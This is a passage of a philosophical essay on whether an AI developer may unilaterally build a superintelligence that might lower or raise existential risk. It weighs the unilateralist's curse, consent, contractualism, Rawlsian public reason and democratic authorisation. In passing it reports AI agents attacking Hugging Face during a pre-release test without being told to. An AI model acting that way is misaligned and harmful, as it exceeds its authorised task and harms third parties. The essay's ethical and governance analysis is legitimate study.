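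One reply is that scholars in the past were far too deferential for other reasons, and the curse happened to partly correct this by making them more likely to act alone. The other reply is that humanity was lucky, as an overconfident gambler can be. Bostrom and colleagues argue that such luck could have lasted for centuries because the outcomes may have depended on one another, so that all those projects amounted to a single large bet on science, which humanity won.

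These replies have different consequences for AI. If humanity was lucky, developers should adopt the principle now, but if the reason was excessive deference, they should adopt it only if that deference has gone, because otherwise conformity would make matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues think it may have largely gone in science, where people now win prizes for originality. It seems weaker still among AI companies, which can earn enormous sums by being first.

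In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, David Hornbein (2020) replies that the pressure to conform is permanent, that dissenters still risk lawsuits, lost funding and worse, and that better ways of doing things are hard to find. He names people who did great good by acting alone, including Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman.

Most of these examples differ from the AI case. Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis and Tubman led people out of slavery, so their opponents weren't altruists with a different estimate of the common good. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, and a hospital could have dropped the practice if he had been wrong. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. His example supports refusing to take part in a catastrophe more than it supports risking causing one.

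Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution. But he thinks people already understand the dangers there, and that those who want restraint should argue from specific harms. That is reasonable advice when the harms are clear. But most of the AI experts in Field's survey hadn't heard of one of the main arguments for expecting harm from AI, and those who know the arguments still disagree about them. The principle is meant for cases where argument has failed to produce agreement.

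### Ellsberg and powerful groups

Conformity can also protect people who are abusing their power. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military situation in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. If he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss Ellsberg's case in both versions of their paper. The 2013 version also includes Galileo and a criminal cartel that any member can destroy by leaving. Society is better off if the cartel's members don't defer to one another. The 2016 version omits both of these examples. In both versions, they answer that Ellsberg could have imagined a larger group of voters, since many Americans outside the government might have wanted him to publish.

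This answer seems right, but it shows that the principle is incomplete. A person can't apply it without first deciding whose opinions count, and that choice can reverse the result. For example, if an employee discovers that an AI company is hiding a dangerous test result, colleagues with access to the result might vote to keep it secret, while the people the AI could kill would probably vote to disclose it.

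A leak of that kind also gives other people information they can use to make their own judgment, whereas building exposes them to the risk whatever they think. The principle should therefore restrain the employee much less than the company, unless the leaked information is dangerous in itself, like the hydrogen bomb design that *The Progressive* published.

### Where existing safeguards fail

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often deals with the problem already. A researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria and might have side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist partly to find such dangers. Most entrepreneurs with unpopular ideas will fail, but society benefits when they try. He also doubts that one city would try to cool the planet against the world's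 objections, since governments usually settle such matters through long negotiations.

He thinks the curse matters most in three cases: small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. For the first, he cites research on flu viruses that could escape from a laboratory. Scientists defended it with internal reviews and appeals to the value of knowledge, which may work for ordinary experiments but weren't designed for a possible pandemic. For the second, he cites leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments had no effective way to catch the harm. He places future AI in all three.

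Developers can apply his argument by asking whether somebody else would catch their mistake in time. A company releasing a mediocre chatbot can probably rely on customers and regulators to respond, but one training a far more capable system can't be as confident that they will. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a test that was supposed to reveal dangers before release. Governments could build stronger checks, which would give developers less reason to doubt their own judgment.

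### Mistakes nobody can undo

The argument from past dissenters relies on the fact that people could usually correct the ones who were wrong. Suppose again that half of all projects are worth 2 points and half are harmful, but that people notice the harmful ones early and stop them after a loss of 0.2 points. The average gain per project is 0.91 points if each of the five developers acts on its own estimate, and 0.75 points if they decide by majority vote. Acting alone does better because missing a good project forfeits 2 points, ten times the loss from starting a harmful one.

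If nobody can undo the harm and the full 2 points are lost, the vote becomes the better method, scoring 0.55 points against 0.12 for acting alone. The two methods do equally well when the harm from a mistake is about a third as large as the benefit from a success. In most scientific dissent, a mistake probably did less harm than that. An incorrect theory of the planets wastes astronomers' time, but a later astronomer can refute it.

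A reader of Hornbein's essay similarly wrote that the curse is good "until it suddenly isn't", because new inventions could end human history. Another reader replied that people in every age could claim their own technology was different. That is a fair warning against making the claim too freely, but few earlier inventions could plausibly have killed everyone.

Irreversibility weakens the argument from dissenters but does not defeat it. If more than about three-quarters of the projects were good, and the good ones did as much good as the bad ones did harm, letting each developer act alone would produce better results than a majority vote, even if nobody could undo the harm. A developer could defend acting alone on that basis, but it would need independent evidence that dangerous AI projects usually turn out well.

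## Whether lowering everyone's total risk makes consent unnecessary

The principle of conformity restrains developers because they make mistakes. Suppose one developer has made no mistakes, and its AI really does carry a 6% risk, so building it cuts total existential risk from 12% to 9.8%. Assume for now that any catastrophe would kill everybody, and that everybody would otherwise live through the century. The question is whether the developer wrongs people by building its AI without asking anyone.

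Most of the remaining danger comes from the developer, whose AI accounts for 6 of the 9.8 points. If the disasters that AI can't prevent would also have happened without it, then in 1,000 centuries like this one, building would save humanity in about 75 and destroy it in about 53 others that would have gone well. That is a net gain of 22, but the developer's decision would cause everyone's death in those 53 centuries.

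Unilaterally trading AI risk against other risks on humanity's behalf is a risk imposition, meaning that it exposes other people to a chance of harm they haven't agreed to. Utilitarians, who judge an act by its effect on total well-being, see no special problem with this. The encyclopaedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that they make no moral distinction between taking a serious risk for some gain and exposing someone else to the same risk for the same gain. Most other moral theories do make that distinction.

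Exposing someone to a risk can plausibly wrong them even if it never harms them. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam. He never notices her, but she still seems to have wronged him. By the same reasoning, a developer could wrong people even if its AI turned out to be safe. But Adam got nothing from Beth's drive, whereas the developer has made people safer overall.

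### Actual consent

Actual consent means that people know about a risk and agree to it beforehand. A developer whose project put all of humanity at risk would need consent from about eight billion people, including infants and people nobody can reach. If one person in a million refused, about 8,000 people would veto the project.

The same requirement would forbid driving, because every driver puts strangers at some risk. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep a right against being put at risk without banning ordinary life. One is to count only risks above some threshold as violations. The other is to let other considerations override the right, with compensation for the people whose right is overridden.

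Neither a risk threshold nor compensation helps the developer much. A 6% chance of killing someone is far above any threshold low enough to protect people from reckless drivers, and after an extinction there would be nobody to pay or receive compensation. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that people could not realistically repair. Building AI would break that rule, although a nuclear war that AI might have prevented would be just as hard to repair.

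Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that an acceptable rule must also respect the rights of the people who impose risks. That explains why people may drive, since they could hardly live normal lives if any pedestrian could forbid it. The argument gives less support to AI developers, who can live normal lives without building a superintelligence.

### Hypothetical consent

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they knew the facts and thought carefully. It avoids the veto because the developer doesn't have to ask anyone. A person who wanted only to survive the century would prefer a 9.8% risk to a 12% one, so the developer could claim that everyone would have agreed.

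But people often care about other things too, and those who decide for them can guess wrong. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. People who made decisions for the patients systematically underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. A developer guessing what eight billion strangers would accept knows far less about them than those people knew about the patients. Hypothetical consent is therefore better evidence of what would be good for people than of what they would choose, and it gives a developer no reason to avoid asking them when it can.

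### Contractualism before and after the event

Contractualists ask whether a developer could justify its act to each person separately. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is right only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so many small benefits can't add up to outweigh one person's death. For example, contractualists would save one woman from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a mild headache (Rüger 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*).

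Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick judges an act by each person's prospects beforehand, a view known as ex ante contractualism. As Rüger explains it, the strength of a person's objection to a risk of death is the strength of their objection to certain death multiplied by the probability of dying. Ex post contractualists instead compare the foreseeable outcomes for different individuals, as Suikkanen describes it in "Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism".

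Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. Frick chooses the second because it gives every child better prospects. An ex post contractualist chooses the first, because about a thousand children would die after getting the second, and each would have a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg.

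Frick's view supports the AI developer. Building the AI raises each person's chance of survival from 88% to 90.2%, so the developer could offer everyone the justification Rüger gives for the riskier vaccine: "When we had to choose, we did what was in your own best interest."

The ex post view gives a less clear answer here than for the vaccines. Some children are practically certain to die of the virus after getting the second vaccine, but there's a 94% chance that the AI kills nobody. Zameska describes a version that counts the full value of an outcome, however unlikely. On that version, people killed by AI have an objection to building, and people killed in a war have an equally strong objection to not building. Everyone dies in either case, so comparing the number of victims doesn't break the tie. Rüger prefers a version that considers how likely the deaths are, which would presumably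 favour building, since 9.8% is less than 12%.

The two views disagree more clearly if AI harms only some people. Rüger describes 26 hostages, one of whom is in a weaker glass box. Somebody has to choose whether a villain shoots that hostage dead or fires at the other 25 and slightly disfigures them. If nobody knows who is in the weaker box, each hostage's expected outcome is slightly better under the first option (9.62 out of 10, compared with 9.52). Ex ante contractualism therefore allows one death to spare the others a fairly minor injury, but would forbid it if people knew which hostage would die. Similarly, it could permit an AI that would put one country in 26 under a permanent dictatorship, as long as nobody knew which country and everyone else benefited a little.

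This seems to me a serious problem for the ex ante view.

 

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between the two views as a dilemma. If contractualists consider actual outcomes, they have trouble justifying the risks in most public policy. If they consider only expected outcomes, their view becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which lets gains to some people outweigh losses to others.

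A third version depends on whether the 6% is an objective risk or only reflects ignorance. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes reducing the strength of an objection only for objective risk. Much of the uncertainty about AI may be ignorance. Once a developer has trained a system, whether it would turn on people could already be largely settled, even though nobody knows the answer. If it would, everyone has an objection at nearly full strength. But a developer can't act on a fact it doesn't know, and Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist.

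### Hansson's fair exchange

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that can be overridden. An equitable system of risk-taking can override it if the system works to the advantage of the person at risk. For example, pedestrians can accept the risk from traffic because they also travel by bus and eat food that arrives by lorry.

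The developer's AI meets the second half of the condition if it makes each person safer. But Hansson's condition applies to a system, and a system that lets one developer build for this reason would have to let others do the same. If two developers each build an AI with an independent 6% risk, total risk is 15.2%, higher than the 12% without AI, even though either AI alone would have made everyone safer.

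The exchange also has to be fair. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. An AI developer has all three roles. Most other people bear the same risk, get a smaller share of the profits and decide nothing. Sharing the profits more widely would improve the exchange for them, but they would still have no say in the decision.

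### The surgeon and the town

Suppose a surgeon finds an unconscious patient with an illness that kills 12% of people who have it. An operation would cut that risk to 4%, but it has a 6% chance of killing the patient. These are the same odds as in the AI example. If the patient will die or recover before waking up, nearly everyone would let the surgeon operate. Hypothetical consent and Frick's view support operating. Hansson's view does too, since anyone might be found unconscious one day, and only a strict requirement of actual consent forbids it.

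Now suppose the patient is awake. The odds are the same, and the operation is still in the patient's interest, but a surgeon who operates without asking does something seriously wrong. Better prospects alone can't explain why this is wrong, but a contractualist can also count people's interest in controlling what happens to their bodies. Asking takes a few minutes, so patients could reasonably reject a principle that let surgeons skip it.

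In the third case, officials secretly inoculate a town of 10,000 people through the water supply. Without inoculation, a disease would kill 1,200 of them. The inoculation kills 600, and the disease then kills 376 of the rest, so 224 fewer people die. Beforehand, every resident had a better chance of surviving with the inoculation than without it, but the officials had time to ask the residents and chose not to.

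The officials have one argument that the surgeon lacks, which is that people who refuse inoculation can endanger their neighbours. *Victims, vectors and villains* (Jamrozik, Handfield and Selgelid, 2016) explains that vaccinating some people also protects infants and others who can't safely have the vaccine. This may justify making inoculation compulsory, but it doesn't justify secrecy, because residents can't challenge a rule they've never heard of.

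AI development resembles the town more than the operation, except that most of it isn't secret. Knowing about it helps people argue against it but doesn't let them avoid the risk, because a developer can't build a superintelligence that endangers only the people who agreed. Respecting one person's refusal would therefore deny the benefit to everyone who wanted it.

### Whether AI is an emergency

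A surgeon may treat an unconscious patient without consent because there is no time to ask, the surgeon knows of no refusal, and the treatment benefits that patient. A developer could claim the same exception only if all three conditions held for AI.

In the running example, there is plenty of time to consult people before building. If the other risks are spread evenly over the century, a five-year consultation would raise total risk from 9.8% to about 10.2%. The delay would have to last 29 years to cancel the whole reduction in risk.

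If a careless rival is about to release an AI with a 10% risk, a developer that could prevent this by building first may have only months to act. This is the strongest argument for treating AI as an emergency, but the developers themselves create the urgency, and an agreement to wait would remove it. Ordinary deaths are another reason to hurry, but people who need treatment soon may still be able to give or refuse consent.

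The second condition fails because some people have already refused. MIRI's researchers oppose building superintelligence, and Coxon left the industry over it. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and so has less time to wait for cures than most people, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. These refusals don't show what most people want, but a surgeon who knew that a patient had refused couldn't rely on other patients' consent.

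### An unequal bargain

The third condition, a benefit to the person at risk, holds only for some people. So far everyone in the example has lived through the century, but most people alive today won't. Suppose AI's own risk comes immediately after launch, while the other risks are spread evenly over 100 years. A person's chance of dying in a catastrophe then depends on how many years they have left:

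| Years left | Risk without AI | Risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| 40 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 70 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 12.0% | 9.8% |

Only people with more than about 71 years left to live become safer. An average person, with 40 years left, faces a higher risk of dying in a catastrophe, even though humanity's total risk falls.

Medical benefits could make up for this. A person with ten years left would keep the same life expectancy if AI added about seven months to their life when it went well. A person with 40 years left would need roughly two years. If AI adds much more than that, the old gain more than the young. With 20 extra years for everyone, a person with five years left would accept an AI risk of up to 80% under Bostrom's formula, but a person with 70 years left would accept only up to 22%. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor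 should prefer an earlier launch.

People also differ in the dangers they face. Someone on a remote island might survive a nuclear war but not a hostile superintelligence, so they gain less from AI that prevents wars. A developer can't say what "everyone" would agree to without deciding how much each person's interests should count.

### People who don't exist yet

Future people cannot consent or refuse. Building AI would affect who meets and has children, so the decision would change which people are alive a century from now. Few of them could complain that the other choice would have been better for them, because they would never have existed under it.

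That makes it hard for contractualists to count their interests, since contractualism relies on objections from particular individuals. According to Rüger, Frick accepts that contractualism sometimes has to be combined with other principles, such as concern about a much greater loss of life. An obvious use of such a principle would be to protect humanity's chance of survival.

Giving future people a full right against harm would create a different problem. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) point out in *The paralysis argument* that everyday actions have major, unforeseeable long-term effects. If ordinary rules against doing harm covered all these effects, people should do as little as possible, which is absurd. Mogensen and MacAskill favour a demanding duty to benefit others, with a focus on the long term.

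Even consent from everyone alive wouldn't protect future people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than is rational for humanity as a whole. If AI offered a lifespan of 1,400 years, everyone alive might agree to a 50% risk of extinction, and future people would lose most of their chance to exist.

If the AI risk is 6%, building raises the chance that humanity survives the century, which is good for future generations, but it also raises the average living person's risk of dying in a catastrophe from 5.0% to 7.5%. Unless AI also brings the person enough medical benefit to offset the added risk, the developer is protecting future people by leaving that person worse off, even though it could have asked for their consent.

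## Whether a private estimate can justify a public risk

The developer in the last section knew that its AI carried a 6% risk. Real developers have only estimates, and they often can't show other people why they should believe them. Suppose the party that puts AI risk at 5% decides to build, which by its own estimates lowers total risk from 12% to 8.8%. When the party that puts AI risk at 60% asks why everyone should have to accept this, the developer answers by citing its own 5% estimate.

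Philosophers faced an earlier form of this problem when they asked what gives a government the right to rule people who disagree about justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, the social contract theorists concluded that private judgment couldn't legitimize power over a diverse public. The American political philosopher John Rawls later gave an influential account of what makes such power legitimate.

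### Rawls's standard

Under Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, as Rost (2026) summarises it in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, rulers may use political power only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) applied a similar condition to particular laws, holding that people exercise political power properly only if they sincerely believe that their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept those reasons. The developer may well meet the first condition, since it believes its 5% estimate, but it has trouble meeting the second.

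Public reason is the requirement that decisions be justified by considerations all reasonable people could accept. It doesn't require everyone to actually agree, so one stubborn person has no veto. But being right isn't enough to justify a decision. Defenders of public reason compare it with a trial, according to Jonathan Quong's entry *Public Reason* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A court excludes hearsay even though a trial is meant to find the truth and the hearsay might be true.

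Rawls calls people reasonable if they offer others fair terms of cooperation, keep to those terms when others do, and accept that honest, intelligent people will keep disagreeing about many things. He was thinking mainly of religion and morality, but some of the causes of disagreement he lists apply just as well to AI risk. Evidence is often complex and conflicting, and people weigh it differently depending on their life experience. Rawls wanted citizens to settle factual questions using widely accepted truths and uncontroversial science, and to leave out elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. Forecasts of AI risk are at least as disputed as most economic theories.

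### The argument against the developer

Rawls's standard supports the following argument:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on everybody needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept.
2. A personal probability that other people can't check can't be part of such a justification.
3. The developer's case for building depends on a probability of that kind.
4. The developer therefore acts illegitimately if it builds, even if its estimate is accurate.

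Most of the developer's case is easy to accept. Reasonable people want to survive, and Rawls lists the common defence and the general welfare among the values that citizens can appeal to. The arithmetic is public too. Anyone can confirm that if r is 12% and s is 4%, building lowers total risk as long as a is below 8.3%. The trouble is that nobody else can confirm that a is 5%. (They may also doubt r and s, which come from similar guesswork.)

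Even if a developer's estimate of a 5% risk is accurate, it could fail to justify taking the risk, because other people can't tell whether the estimate is accurate when the developer decides, and they could hardly tell afterwards. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, and then the AI turns out to be safe. That person should now be only 54% confident that the risk was 5%.

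### Whether companies have to meet it

Rawls would probably not have applied public reason to a company. He applied it to judges, officials and candidates for office, and only when they deal with the constitution or matters of basic justice. He excluded civil society and its private associations, which he called the background culture. On that view, an AI company does not have to justify its research to everyone, just as a church does not have to justify its doctrines to everyone.

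Some later philosophers apply the standard more widely. Charles Larmore argues that forcing people to do something for reasons they couldn't accept treats them merely as means, and this could apply to private force as much as to state force. But building AI may not force anyone to do anything, because the developer gives no orders and makes no threats.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to force. He imagines an online world, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. The designers never need to threaten anyone, and the residents cannot disobey, but it still matters what gives the designers the right to choose the rules.

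Lazar writes about the power that technology companies have over their users. His reasons for being suspicious of power also apply to a developer that endangers people, although he doesn't discuss extinction and such a developer isn't governing people in his sense, which involves settling and enforcing the rules of a community. When one person has power over others, he writes, those others risk wrongful interference, no longer stand as equals, and together lose control of their society. A developer that decides alone whether eight billion people face a 5% risk of extinction has that kind of power over them. The church doesn't, because people who reject its doctrines can stay away.

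A second reply applies Rawls's theory to legislators, so nobody has to extend it to companies. A company can build AI only because the law lets it, and the police would stop anyone who tried to shut down its datacentres by force. Legislators therefore have to justify a law that leaves the decision to the company, and whether citizens live or die is surely a matter of basic justice. This reply is safer but incomplete, because Rawls was describing how the citizens of one democracy should treat one another, and most of the people the AI could kill are citizens of other countries.

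### Whether an estimate can be a public reason

Some of Rawls's followers think people may appeal to a scientific claim in public justification only if scientists agree on it. No estimate of AI risk would pass that test, because serious people's estimates range from well under 1% to more than 60%.

Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, consider the test too strict. They argue that governments were arguably right to act early in the COVID-19 pandemic, although scientists hadn't agreed on whether masks and school closures worked. In their view, people can use a scientific claim in public justification only if shared standards of evaluation support it, and those standards can support a claim that some experts reject. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* defends a similar position.

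An engineer's estimate that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing in a flood could pass this more generous test, because other engineers can repeat the calculation and check it against what happened to similar bridges. The developer's 5% depends partly on its priors and partly on guesses about how companies and governments will behave. The worried experts and sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment still disagreed widely after weeks of discussion, which suggests they didn't share enough standards to settle the question.

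The developer could hedge by weakening its claim until everyone can accept it. It could say, for instance, that AI risk is between 1% and 60%. Few people would object, but the break-even point falls within that range, so the estimate can't justify either building or refusing to build. Ward and Creel give a similar example from climate science. A forecast that the average temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century is very likely to be right, but no government could base a policy on it.

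Stating an assumption works better. The developer might explain that its 5% assumes people will very probably take what Amodei calls the right path. A critic can accept the rest of the calculation, put in a lower probability that people will do so, and get a risk above the break-even level. The two still disagree about whether to build, but they now know the disagreement is about how people will act, and they can look for evidence about that.

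Even when all the evidence is available, someone has to judge whether it is good enough to act on, and that judgment is partly moral. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Suppose a is either 2% or 20%. Building would lower total risk by 6.1 points in the first case and raise it by 11.2 points in the second. Someone who thinks causing a point of risk is as bad as failing to prevent one should build if they are at least 65% confident that a is 2%. Someone who thinks causing it is twice as bad should require 79%. Reasonable people hold both views, so a developer that declares its evidence sufficient also decides a moral question for everyone else.

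Premise 2 has one important exception. People can rely on a forecaster whose reasoning they don't understand if they can check the forecaster's record. This resembles Joseph Raz's view of authority, which, as Rost explains, requires people to be able to assess an authority's performance but not to follow its reasoning. No one has a record of predicting whether superintelligence will kill everyone, but a developer could build one on smaller questions, such as what its next model will be able to do and how its safeguards will fail. Success on those questions would make its 5% estimate more credible, though the developer might still be wrong about a much more powerful system.

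### If no estimate can pass

One objection is that the argument rules out too much. If there is no shared method for estimating AI risk, the 60% estimate is as private as the 5%. A government that banned AI because of the 60% estimate would also impose a decision on people for reasons they could reasonably reject.

Critics of public reason have long complained that it can't answer many important questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways this could happen. Public reason may provide too little material for any answer, or it may support several answers without showing which is best. AI seems closer to the second case, because people can make respectable arguments from shared values both for building it and for refusing to build it.

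Rawls thought that citizens could still make a legitimate decision in such a case. If officials and citizens all offer reasons that others might reasonably accept, the law that the majority supports is legitimate and binds those who voted against it. A government could therefore approve an AI project after a public debate even though some of its citizens still put the risk at 60%. The developer couldn't claim this legitimacy for the same project, because nobody else took part in its decision. This interpretation makes the argument much more plausible, because it lets people act together when they are uncertain while still forbidding one party to act for everyone on its own estimate.

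If AI would save lives, a developer that declines to build it might also need to justify that decision. Public reason usually applies to people who exercise power, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is controversial to exempt people who merely refuse to help.

People who estimate the risk differently can also agree on a rule. Suppose a law required outside tests before anyone trained a larger model. The party whose estimate is 1% might accept it because it costs little and restrains careless rivals, while the party whose estimate is 60% might accept it because the tests could reveal a danger in time. Philosophers such as Gerald Gaus think a rule is justified if each person has a good reason of their own to accept it. Quong also requires that everybody can recognise those reasons as valid. The testing law seems to meet even his standard, since both parties can see the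 point of restraining careless rivals and finding dangers early.

The standard's effect depends on who counts as reasonable. If the developer can dismiss the party with the 60% estimate as irrational, its own 5% estimate passes easily and the standard protects nobody. If everyone counts, however badly they reason, nothing will ever pass. Raz suspected that there is no stable position between these two. For AI risk, though, it would be hard to exclude either side, because the worried experts and the sceptics in the institute's experiment could each summarise the other's arguments well, roughly as one would expect of reasonable people who disagree.

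### Being right and being entitled to decide

Even if a developer's staff know more about AI than anybody else, it doesn't follow that everyone should accept their estimate of the risk. The philosopher David Estlund calls this leap from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". As Rost explains it, knowing more or being able to make better policy doesn't automatically give someone legitimate authority to rule. An accountant may know far better than a client how to invest the client's money, but isn't entitled to move it without permission.

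Estlund's distinction applies even to reliable experts. If the developer were the best forecaster in the world, its 5% estimate would give other people a strong reason to ask for its advice and to change their own estimates. The developer would still need a further argument to show that it may build before they have decided.

The best argument that a private estimate can justify a public risk is that democracies already let experts make important decisions. Central banks set interest rates without persuading every borrower, and judges overrule elected politicians. But Rost points out that these experts get their authority from someone else. A legislature or electorate gives them a task, monitors how they perform it, and can take it back. An AI company that appoints itself to make such decisions has no such arrangement with the people it endangers.

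*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers told the commission investigating the disaster that they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The developer's 5% is 5,000 times that. For the shuttle, everyone knew whose job it was to get the risk right, but we don't yet have institutions to do that job for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that an AI that might threaten the whole species needs a much stricter safety standard than NASA's.

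A fixed limit of this kind leaves out the risk of not acting. NASA could have left the shuttle on the ground in complete safety, but in the running example humanity faces a 12% risk even if nobody builds AI. The comparison is more useful for showing that a public body could make NASA's managers explain their number.

Experts may also become harder to supervise as AI improves. Rost examines a proposal to give a superintelligence limited authority over people, judges it on six conditions, such as accountability and resistance to institutional decay, and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, but Rost thinks the other two need new political theory. One of these is the failure to meet the condition of public reason, which occurs because citizens can't assess reasons they can't understand. A company could face a milder version of this problem without giving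 an AI any authority. If it asked a superhuman system to estimate the risk of the next one and got the answer "2%", its own staff might be no more able to check the figure than anyone else.

### When waiting could be fatal

People who want to act quickly can point to the pandemic. A government that waited for scientists to agree about masks might have let many people die. Similarly, while a careful developer waits for the public to assess its estimate, a reckless rival might release a more dangerous AI.

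Lazar accepts that unaccountable power may sometimes be the only way to meet a grave and urgent threat, though he thinks such emergencies should be rare. He argues that outside an emergency, a ruler who could make their power accountable without unreasonable sacrifice has to do so, even if the benefits would otherwise outweigh the objections.

The pandemic is a weaker precedent for a company than it looks. The governments that closed schools already had the authority to do so, they could reopen the schools if closing them was a mistake, and voters in democracies could later remove those governments. None of this is true of a developer that releases a superintelligence. Public reason also requires the developer to wait only until it has a case that reasonable people could accept, not until every sceptic agrees. In the running example, five years of consultation would add about 0.4 points to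 total risk.

If a rival is about to release a dangerous AI, five years is much too long. But then other people need to be able to check the claim about the rival. Otherwise, any developer could escape the requirement by announcing an emergency, and its estimate of the rival's progress would be just as private as its estimate of its own risk. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand. AI companies have worried about their rivals for years, so an exception for dangerous rivals might never end.

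### What would make an estimate public

An estimate can be more or less public. The developer could make its 5% easier to check in five ways:

1. It could disclose the evidence, including test results that count against it.
2. It could state its assumptions, starting with what counts as a catastrophe and over what period.
3. It could describe its method well enough for others to repeat it.
4. It could let outsiders whom it didn't choose review the work.
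5. It could publish the estimates of staff who disagree.

Repeating the method would show how much of the estimate comes from the evidence. If five teams worked separately from the same material and got between 3% and 7%, the evidence would seem to support building. If their estimates ranged from 2% to 20%, the 5% estimate would reflect the judgment of the team that produced it more than the risk from AI.

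*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of experts, includes the proposal that laboratories state publicly how much risk they are willing to take. It also proposes that they publish the results of internal risk assessments and outside scrutiny, except where this would unduly reveal proprietary information or itself create significant risk. These exceptions are understandable, since nobody should publish instructions for making a weapon, but they may remove the evidence an outsider needs. Reviewers could see the secret material and report whether they agree with the company's figure, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers.

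Anthropic's 2026 public case for building AI meets some of these tests. The table uses statements from that year by Dario Amodei and the company's current and former staff.

| Test | What an outsider can check | What an outsider can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | AI agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to | Whether rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices as often as Amodei believes |
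| Assumptions | Amodei assumes that authoritarian states won't stop, and that good choices can make the risk "very small" | How likely companies and governments are to make those choices |
| Method | The steps of his argument | How he got from the company's research to "very small" |
| Outside review | Zvi Mowshowitz's published criticisms | Whether unpublished research would answer them |
| Dissent | Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, and Jacob Coxon's statement | How many of their colleagues agree with them |

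Anthropic does best on dissent, although some of the credit belongs to its staff, who spoke for themselves. It does worst on method, because nobody can compare "very small" with a break-even of 8.3%, or find the mistake in a calculation they haven't seen. Amodei objects that a single figure doesn't show how much the risk depends on people's conduct. That is a good reason to publish three figures: the risk if people act responsibly, the risk if they don't, and the chance that they will.

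A system card, a developer's account of how it tested a new model, can fill some of the gaps. If the developer has released the model, outsiders can repeat many of the tests, though probably not those run on earlier versions or with the safeguards switched off. But the decision to build a superintelligence depends on how a much more capable system would behave, and on the risks of war and disease without it. No test of the current model can measure either of these.

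### Who authorised the laboratories

A developer could pass all five tests and still lack the right to decide. Lazar separates three questions about power: what people use it for, how they use it, and who has the right to use it. Publishing an estimate helps with the first two. His example for the third is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. He thinks that the board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it lacks authority because Facebook created it unilaterally. A review panel appointed by an AI company would lack authority for the same reason.

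In Lazar's view, authority has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. Every decision-maker makes mistakes, but people who have authorised one accept some of that risk in advance, so they have a weaker complaint when a careful decision turns out badly. If an elected body approved an AI project at a 5% risk and the project failed, it would have taken the gamble partly on behalf of its voters, whereas a developer acting alone would have taken it on behalf of people who never authorised it to.

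Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue in *AGI and Democracy* that a few people at very few companies are deciding whether to build AGI, which they call "self-evidently undemocratic". They want the public to decide whether to build it at all, whereas most of the debate has been about how to make it safer. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology.

The companies could argue, among other things, that they are authorised because the law allows what they do. But Lazar distinguishes between a law that endorses something and a law that is silent about it, and legislators who have never voted on superintelligence have hardly approved it. President Trump's voluntary partnership with developers is better evidence of approval, because an elected government chose it. But it deals mainly with checking models before release, and only Americans elected him.

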